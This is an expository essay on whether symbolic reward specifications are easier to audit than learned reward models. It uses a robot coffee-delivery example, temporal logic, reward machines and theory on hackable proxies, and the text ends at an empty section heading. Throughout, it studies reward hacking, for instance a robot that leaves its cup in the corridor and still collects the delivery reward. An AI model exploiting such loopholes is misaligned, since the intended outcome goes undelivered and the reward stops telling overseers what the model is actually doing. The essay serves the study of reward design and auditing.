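# Are Symbolic Reward Specifications Easier to Audit than Learned Reward Models?

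## What symbolic and learned rewards are, and what an audit checks

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a building, a game or a conversation, and a program scores its behaviour with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the reward. A run (usually called a "trajectory" in papers) is the step-by-step record of one attempt. A run's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

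In that procedure, the designers' intent affects the agent only through the reward. If the reward is high for behaviour they would never accept, training still pushes the policy towards that behaviour. So someone has to audit the reward specification, which is whatever assigns the rewards. Some specifications are symbolic, which means a person writes them in a language with defined meaning, as an automaton, a temporal logic formula or a program. Others are learned reward models, neural networks that developers train on human or AI judgments of behaviour.

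An audit tries to prevent reward hacking. A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes this as behaviour that maximises the reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper definition. It compares the true reward, which matches the intent, with the proxy used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

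Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it omits the kitchen. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, and part of an auditor's job is to identify those cases.

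A loophole is behaviour that earns high reward but violates what the reward's designer intended. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a loophole. A reward can have a loophole that no policy has exploited yet.

### One errand in three symbolic forms

A robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the plants. The errand is a variant of one that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set in a small grid of squares with a coffee machine, an office and some breakable decorations, and researchers still use that grid as a test case. Three propositions, yes-or-no facts about the world, are enough to describe it:

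- c: the robot picks up coffee
- o: the robot is in the office
- d: the robot is on a plant

A symbolic reward needs a labelling function, which decides from raw observations which propositions are true at each step. In a grid, it only looks up the robot's square on a map. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which the robot starts next to the coffee machine, steps onto its square, steps back and walks down two squares into the office. The labelling function turns this run into five sets of true propositions: {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}. A symbolic reward can use only the information in this sequence.

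**As a reward machine.** A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads these sets one at a time, moves between its own internal states and pays reward on the moves. Formally it consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, some terminal states, a function that gives the next state for each state and set of propositions, and a function that gives the reward. (Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version "simple"; their general one returns a whole reward function at each step where the simple one returns a number.) For the coffee errand:

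| State | What is true now | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | d | failed (end) | 0 |
| start | c and not d | fetched | 0 |
| start | anything else | start | 0 |
| fetched | d | failed (end) | 0 |
| fetched | o and not d | delivered (end) | 1 |
| fetched | anything else | fetched | 0 |

On the five-step run above, the machine stays in "start" for one step, moves to "fetched" at {c}, stays there for two steps, and gives a reward of 1 at {o}. The internal state serves as memory. It lets the machine reward the robot for being in the office only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine, which a reward that depends only on the robot's present square could not do. The memory is finite, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

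**As a temporal logic formula.** Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its most common variety in this field is linear temporal logic, LTL, which deals with the order of events. The errand in LTL is

`F(c and F o) and G(not d)`

F stands for "at some point, now or later", and G for "at every point from now on". The formula means that at some point the robot picks up coffee, that at that point or later it is in the office, and that it is never on a plant. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) sets out two basic temporal operators for the language, X ("at the next step") and U ("until"), and builds F and G from U as abbreviations. F p means "true until p", and G p means "not F not p".

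*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) uses the inner pattern, "eventually p and then eventually q", for any task with two stages. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) writes coffee delivery slightly differently, as F(c and X F o), where the extra X requires the robot to be in the office at a later step than the coffee. The difference matters only if the coffee machine is inside the office. In that case, the formula without X is satisfied as soon as the robot picks up a cup, while the state machine in the table moves to "fetched" and waits for another step. The example therefore assumes that the coffee machine is outside the office.

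It also assumes that the episode ends on delivery. Otherwise G(not d) would still apply after delivery, and a robot that then stepped on a plant would violate the formula even though the machine had already given the reward. Small mismatches like these are easy to introduce and hard to spot, even in a formula with three propositions.

Still, LTL formulas and reward machines correspond closely. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes progression, a procedure that rewrites a formula after each step so that it describes what remains of the task. Once the robot has its coffee, F(c and X F o) becomes F o, "reach the office", which is what the machine's state "fetched" stands for. Shao calls LTL declarative because it specifies what should happen, and reward machines procedural because they define how to reward the agent. LTL can also express a condition on an infinite run, such as that the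 robot visits the office infinitely often. According to Shao, reward machines can't do this, although a machine without terminal states can run forever and reward each visit.

However, a formula is only true or false of a run, and training needs numbers. Most methods translate the formula into an automaton and then construct a reward on top of it, so reading the formula alone doesn't tell a person what the reward is. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* adds that plain LTL is too strict for learning. If the robot touches a leaf once, G(not d) is false for that run, whatever the robot does next.

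When distances and deadlines matter, engineers use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds clock times and numerical signals. An STL version of the errand could require arrival within 300 seconds and a distance of more than 0.3 metres from the nearest plant at all times. An auditor would then also need to check whether those two limits are appropriate.

**As a program.** A programmatic reward is ordinary code. Here it takes the list of label sets and returns the reward for the whole run:

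```python
def reward(run):
    fetched = False
    for now in run:
        if "d" in now:
            return 0
        if "c" in now:
            fetched = True
        if "o" in now and fetched:
            return 1
    return 0
```

Under the two assumptions, all three forms give a reward of 1 to exactly the same runs. Code is the most flexible, because it can count, measure, call other programs or run a test suite. This flexibility also makes code harder to check. A tool can list every state of a small automaton and check, for example, that some run can reach the reward, but no such complete list exists for code in general.

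A short specification can grow quickly as tasks are added. *Skill Machines* (2022) gives a formula for a robot that must deliver both coffee and mail without breaking a decoration. Because the robot may collect the two items in either order, the formula has a separate branch for each order. A third item would require six branches.

### The same errand as a learned reward model

Suppose that instead of writing down c, o or d, the designers show people two recordings of the robot at a time and ask which they prefer. The modern form of this method dates to 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. They made several hundred to several thousand choices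 per task.

A neural network then learns to give each step of a clip a score, and the scores add up to a total r for the clip. The link between totals and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

loss = - log P(the clip the person chose), summed over all pairs
```

Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Suppose the robot walks around a plant in clip A and across one in clip B, and the half-trained network gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.82. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70, and the correction to the gap is about four and a half times as strong, in the opposite direction. Christiano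 and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction from 0.82 to 0.79 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

Only the difference between the two totals matters, so totals of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this property for the reward models used in language-model training, where the two items are answers to the same prompt. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a score of 2.0 alone whether the run was good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that people should judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

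According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model also assumes that people's preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference in that number matters, and that the judges are interchangeable. The book adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If half the raters care about plants and half care about speed, the network fits a compromise that may match nobody's intent.

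In exchange, designers can reward behaviour they recognise but cannot define. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

### The loophole in the coffee reward

Suppose the robot picks up the coffee, puts the cup down on the corridor floor, and walks to the office. The labelling function outputs {c}, then some empty sets, then {o}, just as it does when the robot delivers the coffee. The machine gives a reward of 1, the formula is true, and the program returns 1. All three record that the robot once picked up coffee, but not whether it still has any. The name "fetched" makes this harder to notice because readers naturally picture the robot holding a cup.

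Training also gives the robot an incentive to exploit this loophole. Suppose the robot slips onto a plant in 10 out of 100 runs when carrying a full cup, and in 1 out of 100 when carrying nothing. The reward then favours leaving the cup behind, 0.99 to 0.90, but the person waiting for coffee would rank the two policies the other way round. This makes the specified reward and the person's preferences a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

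The loophole does not exist in the original grid, where the agent can only move in four directions and delivers whatever it has when it enters the office. Giving the robot an arm opens the loophole without changing any symbol of the specification. Skalse and colleagues account for this in their definition, which always refers to a particular environment and a particular set of policies, so no one can certify a reward from its text alone.

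The formula is easy to repair. With a proposition h, "the robot is holding a full cup", it becomes F(h and o) and G(not d), which is shorter than before and closer to the intent. But the labelling function now has to recognise a full cup, and a good part of the difficulty lies there. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that symbols must be grounded in the environment to mean anything. They compare an ungrounded specification to a boss's order to fetch a "dax" when nobody knows what a dax is. They report that nearly all deep-learning work with formal languages relies on hand-made labelling functions that read the facts from the simulator, though a few groups train them from examples. Parac and colleagues stress that event detection is noisy outside a simulator. An audit that checks only the symbols in a symbolic reward therefore misses the labelling function,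 which is the component most likely to be wrong.

Whether a learned reward model would have the same loophole depends on the recordings used to train it. If raters saw a robot abandon its cup and marked it down, the network may have learned to score that behavior lower. If no such clip was in the data, nothing constrains its score for one. Very short clips are also a problem, since a rater who sees the robot enter the office may not know that there should be a cup. Christiano and colleagues found that it helps to collect comparisons throughout training, on whatever the policy is currently doing, because this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If a robot started leaving cups in corridors, a rater would soon see it. An auditor could not find out whether the loophole is there by reading the network's weights. Someone would have to think of the abandoned cup, record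 it and look at the score.

### Legibility, loopholes and fidelity

"Easier to audit" can mean several things, and it is worth testing for them separately.

*Legibility* is how well a person can predict from the specification which behaviour it rewards. Researchers can measure it by showing people the formula and a run, asking whether the run earns the reward, and counting the right answers.

*Finding loopholes* can be done by reading the reward's text, using software to search for odd cases, or training an agent on the reward and observing what it does. The last two methods don't require the auditor to read the text.

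*Fidelity* is how closely the reward's ranking of behaviours matches the intended ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, the reward ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient is

```
(P - Q) / sqrt((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))
```

where P counts the pairs on which person and reward agree, Q the pairs they rank in opposite order, X the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the pairs tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not require anyone to know the true reward. It applies to learned rewards as well as written ones; Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, even use a smoothed version of it as the loss for training reward models.

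The coffee errand shows that a specification's fidelity score can change while its legibility stays the same. Take three runs: a clean delivery, a robot that idles in the corridor, and a delivery across a plant. A person who ranks them in that order agrees with the formula on two pairs, and the formula ties the third because both runs earn 0, which gives a coefficient of 0.82. Adding the run with the abandoned cup, which the person places below idling and above trampling, lowers the coefficient to 0.41. The specification is equally legible in both cases, since only the sample of runs has changed. A fidelity score from ordinary runs can therefore look good when the sample misses a loophole. This matters more for rewards than for most measuring instruments, because training pushes the robot toward whatever behavior scores highest, however rare it was in the recordings.

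A learned reward model can show the reverse pattern. It might rank all four runs exactly as the person does, which gives a coefficient of 1, even though no one can predict how it would rank a fifth run.

Real training sets also contain legible rules that miss the intent behind them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains AI agents to comply with written policies, notes that a verifiable reward is exact about its predicates but not about its author's intent. Of 71 training runs that completed the task but were counted as violations, 26 were counted only because a rule had rejected a legitimate action. The symbolic rules did make these errors easier to diagnose. Replaying the untrained model's runs took little compute and revealed the wrongful rejections, along with the name of the rule behind each one. A learned model that wrongly penalized the same actions would have produced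 low scores without identifying a rule.

Even testing a verifier, which accepts or rejects answers, against a reference solution, an answer presumed correct, can fail if both contain the same error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, reports cases where both derived the answer in the same mistaken way, so the verifier passed the test and then rejected every correct answer. These shared mistakes were the leading cause of tasks that wrongly looked unsolvable. *K2-Horizon* now trusts a result of zero successes only after an independent check has substituted the expected answer into the original problem.

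### Auditing a reward and auditing a policy

Developers often judge a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues note that this takes substantial resources and encourages designers to tune the reward to one training algorithm and one environment, so a change in either can undo that tuning. A policy may also behave well only because it has not yet found a loophole in the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that during training the true reward can suddenly collapse while the proxy reward keeps rising. Bad behaviour does not prove that the reward is bad, since training may have failed to find the highest-scoring behaviour.

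Auditors still have to look at behaviour, because reward hacking can't be seen in the score, which can rise whether the robot delivers more coffee or abandons more cups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore tells developers to log every run in full, with the components of its reward and flags for suspicious behaviour. In its example, a reward of 0.42 doesn't explain the misses, but an audit shows that they were ungrounded guesses about obscure entities. Developers can also use the logs to investigate new questions about old runs.

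Examining the policy reveals the loopholes that this policy uses in recorded situations, while examining the reward can in principle reveal loopholes that no policy has used. If symbolic rewards are easier to audit, the advantage should be in examining the reward.

### Where each form is in use

Reward machines and temporal logic are used mostly in research and robotics, usually with simulated robots or grids like the office. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* uses one of each. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) attributes the slow adoption to the labelling function, which someone has to write for each environment and task, and which standard reinforcement learning software doesn't support. The paper's variant drops the labelling function and puts conditions on the raw state, such as a range of coordinates, directly into the automaton.

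Developers usually train large language models with both programmatic rewards and learned reward models. For mathematics and code, they check the final answer or run unit tests, and the reward is often just pass or fail. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes more than 10,000 coding environments with automatic checks. For writing, advice and other work that no test suite can grade, the standard tool has been a Bradley-Terry reward model.

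Many rewards now combine symbolic and learned parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but replaces the conventional reward model for other tasks with a generative one, a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. This grader works from written rubrics, and the model being trained fills the role itself. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a judge model answers yes or no to each criterion of a rubric and a weighted formula combines the answers. A person can read the criteria, but the judge that applies them is a neural network.

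*GLM-5* combines rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models. Rules are precise and interpretable but cover only what a deterministic rule can express. Conventional reward models give steady signals and train efficiently, but policies exploit them more easily. Generative reward models resist exploitation better but give noisier scores. These are developers' judgments about test suites, answer checkers and models that grade prose. The cleanest formal results concern a different kind of symbolic reward, automata with a few states in a simulated office, and may not carry over to test suites and answer checkers, or the reverse.

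## What theory says can be checked

A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Decidable questions are useful to an auditor because an answer that no run of a given kind exists also covers the runs that nobody thought to test. The language a reward is written in determines which questions about it are decidable and how long they take to answer.

### Searching a reward machine

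A reward machine is usually small enough to search completely. To check whether the robot can ever earn the coffee reward, a program begins at the state "start", follows every transition and marks each state it reaches. If "delivered" is still unmarked at the end, no run can earn the reward and the machine contains a mistake.

Comparing two machines takes only slightly more work. The program gives both the same inputs and searches the pairs of states they can reach together, of which two four-state machines have at most 16. If some input makes the machines give different rewards from one of these pairs, the path to that pair, followed by that input, is a run on which they disagree. If no such pair exists, the machines are equivalent. The test catches mismatches that are hard to spot by eye. Suppose an engineer translates F(c and F o) and G(not d) into a machine and compares it with the hand-written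 table for the same errand. The program returns the one-step run {c, o}, in which the coffee machine is inside the office.

An auditor may also want to know what the best possible policy under the reward looks like. Standard algorithms for this assume a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The coffee reward depends on the past, since entering the office pays only after a visit to the coffee machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues get round this by treating each combination of an environment state s and a machine state u as one state of a larger MDP. Any policy earns the same expected return in the larger MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached. If the auditor knows the environment's probabilities, value iteration then finds the best policy. It starts with a value of 0 for every pair and repeats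 the update

```
V(s, u) = max over actions a of  Σ p(s' | s, a) · (r + γ · V(s', u'))
```

until the values settle. Here p is the probability of moving to s', r is the reward, u' is the machine's next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

An office of 100 squares and a machine with four states give 400 pairs. If the robot has an arm, the environment state must also record whether the cup is at the coffee machine, in the robot's grip or on one of the 100 squares, which gives 100 × 102 × 4 = 40,800 pairs. A laptop can easily handle that many, but each additional movable object multiplies the number again.

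Value iteration can expose the abandoned cup even if nobody suspects it. The earlier slip rates were 10 in 100 runs with a full cup and 1 in 100 without. If putting the cup down takes one extra step and γ = 0.95, carrying the cup is worth 0.90 and leaving it behind is worth 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. These values omit the discount for the rest of the walk, which is the same for both. The best policy leaves the cup on the floor, and anyone who watches it will see the problem. With γ = 0.90, leaving the cup is worth only 0.89, so the best policy delivers the coffee. The loophole remains, however, and a learner that doesn't reach the best policy could still use it.

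All of this assumes that the auditor's model of the environment is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a model ranks policies at all differently from the real environment, then any rich enough set of policies contains two that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders. It also bounds the size of these reversals. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities (measured as total variation distance), let γ be the discount factor, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. If 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ), then no policy can score more than ε higher than another in the model and more than ε lower in the environment. With δ = 0.001, the bound allows a reversal of about 0.1 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10, and of about 10 at γ = 0.99, where it is 100. The model therefore has to be more accurate when the distant future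 counts for more.

### Questions about temporal logic

Standard algorithms answer two questions about an LTL formula. The first is whether any run makes the formula true (satisfiability). An unsatisfiable reward formula can never yield reward, and related checks catch some vacuous passes, in which a run satisfies a formula for a trivial reason. The second is whether every run of a given system satisfies the formula (model checking). *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) describes the classical procedure. A tool negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the original formula. It then combines the automaton with the system and searches for an accepted run, which would be a counterexample.

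In the worst case these answers are expensive:

| Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Can any run satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, if the only temporal operators are F and G | NP-complete |
| Does every run of a given system satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does one fixed policy satisfy it often enough, if outcomes are random? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any policy satisfy it often enough, if outcomes are random? | 2EXPTIME-complete |

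Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems can take time on the order of 2^(2^n) for an input of size n. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) reports that satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete even with one proposition, so limiting the number of propositions doesn't make them easier in the worst case. Restricting the operators helps more. According to *Modal Fragments* (2026), satisfiability becomes NP-complete for formulas that use only F and G, as the coffee formula does, or only X. The problem in the last row is harder because it requires searching over all policies instead of checking one, and *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) finds the same doubly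 exponential complexity for several weaker logics.

Episodes that end, such as deliveries, allow a simpler search. A satisfiability checker for ordinary LTL has to find an infinite run, while the one in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2014) needs to find only a finite run. The problem is still PSPACE-complete.

These figures matter less than they seem to, because the computation required depends largely on the length of the formula, and reward formulas tend to be short. The translation into an automaton is a more practical concern. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes how a formula over finite runs becomes an alternating automaton of similar size, then a nondeterministic one, then a deterministic one. Each of the last two conversions creates states that stand for sets of old states, so 10 states can become 1,024 in one conversion. A tool can build states only when it needs them, but that doesn't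 help a person who wants to read the automaton, which is where most methods attach the reward.

### Programs and neural networks

No algorithm can determine, for every reward program written in a general-purpose language, whether the program ever returns 1. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose an engineer writes a reward program that runs another program and returns 1 if that program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a reward program ever returns 1 could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

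Rice's theorem rules out a general method, but many particular programs can still be checked. The coffee program reads its input once and stores a single bit, so a tool can convert it into a reward machine and search that. Without the conversion, the tool would have to search about 10^18 runs of 20 steps, because each step has eight possible label sets. Rewards based on unit tests are harder to check because they run code that the agent has written. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether that code is correct on every input, including those the tests leave out.

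A learned reward model always finishes its computation, so exact answers about it often exist in principle. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. Once a tool assumes one of these two cases for each unit, the network becomes a linear function that a standard method can check quickly. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of cases, and Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Their algorithm delays splitting into cases as long as possible. They ran it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20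 hidden units. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the method promising for larger networks but notes that its running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Reward models for language are much larger, and they are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any input brings a transformer's output up to a given threshold. For a reward model, this means asking whether any answer scores above, say, 5. They proved the problem undecidable for an idealised class of transformers. It becomes decidable if inputs have a maximum length, but is then at least NP-complete for transformers of that class. It is also decidable for the fixed-width arithmetic of real computers, though Sälzer and colleagues call it practically intractable. Their proofs concern encoders, while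 most current reward models are adapted from decoder-style language models, so the results indicate how hard the problem is likely to be but don't settle it for any particular product.

By complexity class alone, an LTL formula looks harder to check than a ReLU network, since PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The formula's practical advantages are its size and its vocabulary. The coffee formula has six operators, while a large reward model has billions of weights. Katz and colleagues could state their safety properties because their networks' inputs were physical quantities, such as speeds and courses. A language reward model takes tokens (pieces of words) as input, and nobody can define in tokens which answers are false or flattering. Exhaustive search would not need such a definition, but it is feasible only for very short inputs.

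### A query about the abandoned cup

An auditor who suspects that the robot can be paid for arriving without coffee can turn the suspicion into a query. It needs the proposition h, "the robot is holding a full cup", which the original reward lacks. The query is whether some run satisfies

`F(c and F(o and not h)) and G(not d)`

Since the episode ends on delivery, such a run earns the reward of 1 and has h false on arrival.

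A satisfiability tool that knows only the formula returns the two-step run {c}, {o}. This isn't much help, because nothing in the formula connects c with h, and in this run the robot picks up coffee without ever holding it. The auditor therefore adds a model of the environment in which picking up a cup makes h true, and h stays true until the robot puts the cup down. A search through the pairs of environment and machine states then returns a run such as this one:

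| Step | What the robot does | True propositions | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts next to the coffee machine | {} | start |
| 2 | steps to the machine and takes a cup | {c, h} | fetched |
| 3 | steps back into the corridor | {h} | fetched |
| 4 | puts the cup on the floor | {} | fetched |
| 5 | walks one square towards the office | {} | fetched |
| 6 | enters the office | {o} | delivered, reward 1 |

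If the auditor corrects the reward to F(h and o) and G(not d), and the episode ends as soon as this formula gives the reward, the same search finds no rewarded run that ends without a cup. This proves the result for every run of the model, of any length, which testing could not do.

If the table omits h, the auditor cannot ask this question. The run becomes {}, {c}, {}, {}, {}, {o}, and a robot that does not use the loophole but pauses for one step in the corridor produces the same sequence. Every formula, reward machine or program that reads only c, o and d must therefore give both robots the same reward, and no query in those three propositions can distinguish them. Such a reward could pass every check while the loophole stays open.

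A learned reward model that scores video does not have this restriction, because the cup on the floor is visible in the video. The model could in principle score the two robots differently, but no practical algorithm can list the runs on which it fails to do so.

### What a reward can express

Markov rewards depend only on the present step (the state, the action and the next state). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, however carefully someone writes or trains it. Such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs.

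A reward without memory cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If such a reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is optimal on every square, so a robot that turns at random is optimal too. A reward machine avoids this problem because it can record the robot's first move in its state and reward only moves that match it.

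*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Adding memory with a reward machine does not help, because an environment paired with a reward machine is itself an ordinary MDP. These limits depend on a reward's inputs and apply to written and learned rewards alike. A learned model that scores each moment separately has the same limitation as a memoryless formula, but one that reads the whole transcript can avoid it.

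Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, so a reward that passes an audit in one building may fail in another. The algorithm is less useful for auditing, though, because it requires a complete statement of which policies are acceptable, and designers who could supply that would have little need for an audit.

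### What an agent can learn from a formula

A correct formula can still be a poor objective for training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies learning algorithms that guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a reasonable number of trials in any environment. It proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if the formula can always be judged true or false within some fixed number of steps. "The robot holds the cup for two steps" meets this condition, but "the robot eventually reaches the office" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet could still arrive later.

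An example with two unmarked buttons shows why. One permanently opens the office door and the other permanently locks it, but each press works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until a press works, the robot can only guess which button is which. To keep the chance of failure down to 10%, the robot needs at least about 1,600 presses if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million, according to a lower bound that Yang and colleagues derive. Because the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses is enough to guarantee success. Discounted rewards avoid the problem because opening a door after a million presses earns almost no reward, so a wrong guess loses almost none.

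The coffee formula does not meet this condition, but it would with a limit of 300 steps per episode. Yang and colleagues list other solutions, such as assuming a minimum value for p or replacing LTL with a similar language that has less demanding semantics. Many methods do the latter and train on a discounted reward that approaches the formula only as certain settings approach a limit. Shao observes that it is unclear in practice how to choose the settings on which these methods' guarantees depend. With these methods, an auditor who has approved the formula must also check the reward used in training.

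### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Unlike the results so far, the work of Skalse and colleagues compares a reward with what its designers wanted, though in the abstract. They call two rewards unhackable on a set of policies if the rewards never rank two of those policies in opposite orders, although one reward may tie policies that the other separates. Two rewards are unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Their main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs on any set of policies with volume. Roughly, a set has volume if it contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly in its action probabilities.

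Their cleaning robot shows how strong this is. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen was harmless only because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If the robot can also act at random, the same omission makes the proxy and the owner's reward a hackable pair. Suppose each room is still worth 1 point to the owner. Policy A cleans only the attic, and only half the time, so it earns 0.5 from the proxy and 0.5 from the owner. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, so it earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. Switching from B to A therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the owner's.

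*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* re-proves the theorem with a geometric argument. One can change any policy slightly in many directions. Unless both rewards rise and fall together in every direction, some change raises one and lowers the other, so the two rewards rank the policies before and after that change in opposite orders. The argument uses only the value each reward gives each policy, so it applies whether those values come from a formula or a neural network. It also covers reward machines if one adds the machine's state, and any finite memory the true reward needs, to the environment's state. Skalse and colleagues direct their warning mainly at learned rewards, which they call "almost certainly hackable", but they also conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to broader human values. The theorem therefore gives neither symbolic nor learned rewards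 an advantage.

The theorem covers all stochastic policies, including ones that no training run would produce, but Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets have volume. It fails for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For these sets, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found and excluded. This exception offers little reassurance about language models, which sample their words from probabilities that training adjusts in small steps. However, a neural policy with few parameters may be able to reach only a set of policies without volume. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues found some examples where a useful unhackable proxy exists and others where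 none does.

The more damaging objection is that the definition counts trivial and unlikely cases as hackable. A reversal of one part in a million is enough. So is a policy that the owner would love but the proxy scores poorly, even if training is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem is best read as a reason not to expect a guarantee of perfect safety for any proxy. It doesn't show how large the loopholes are or how easily training finds them, which is where written and learned rewards might differ.

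### What the algorithms leave to people

An auditor can get exact answers to decidable questions about a symbolic reward, but someone must first choose the propositions, model the environment and think of the questions. Someone must also judge whether a run returned by the check exploits a loophole or is a clever way of doing the job. Practical tools can't give comparable answers about a large learned reward model, so an auditor can test a suspicion on examples but can seldom rule it out.

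Algorithms can help an auditor think of questions. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications by hand as tedious and error-prone, and survey tools that infer an LTL formula from example runs that people have marked as good or bad. An auditor could infer a formula, test whether it is equivalent to the hand-written one, and show a person every run that one formula accepts and the other rejects. Some of the tools need only good runs. The smallest formula that fits those is "true", which accepts every run, so one such tool looks for the most specific formula up to a given size.

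A tool that takes both good and bad runs could reveal a gap in the vocabulary. If people mark the pausing robot as good and the robot that abandons its cup as bad, the tool receives the same sequence of c, o and d with opposite marks. No formula can fit both, which shows that a proposition is missing. But this contradiction appears only if someone has already recorded a robot leaving its cup on the floor, and finding the loophole in a learned reward model would require the same kind of recording.

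## Experiments with people who read and write specifications

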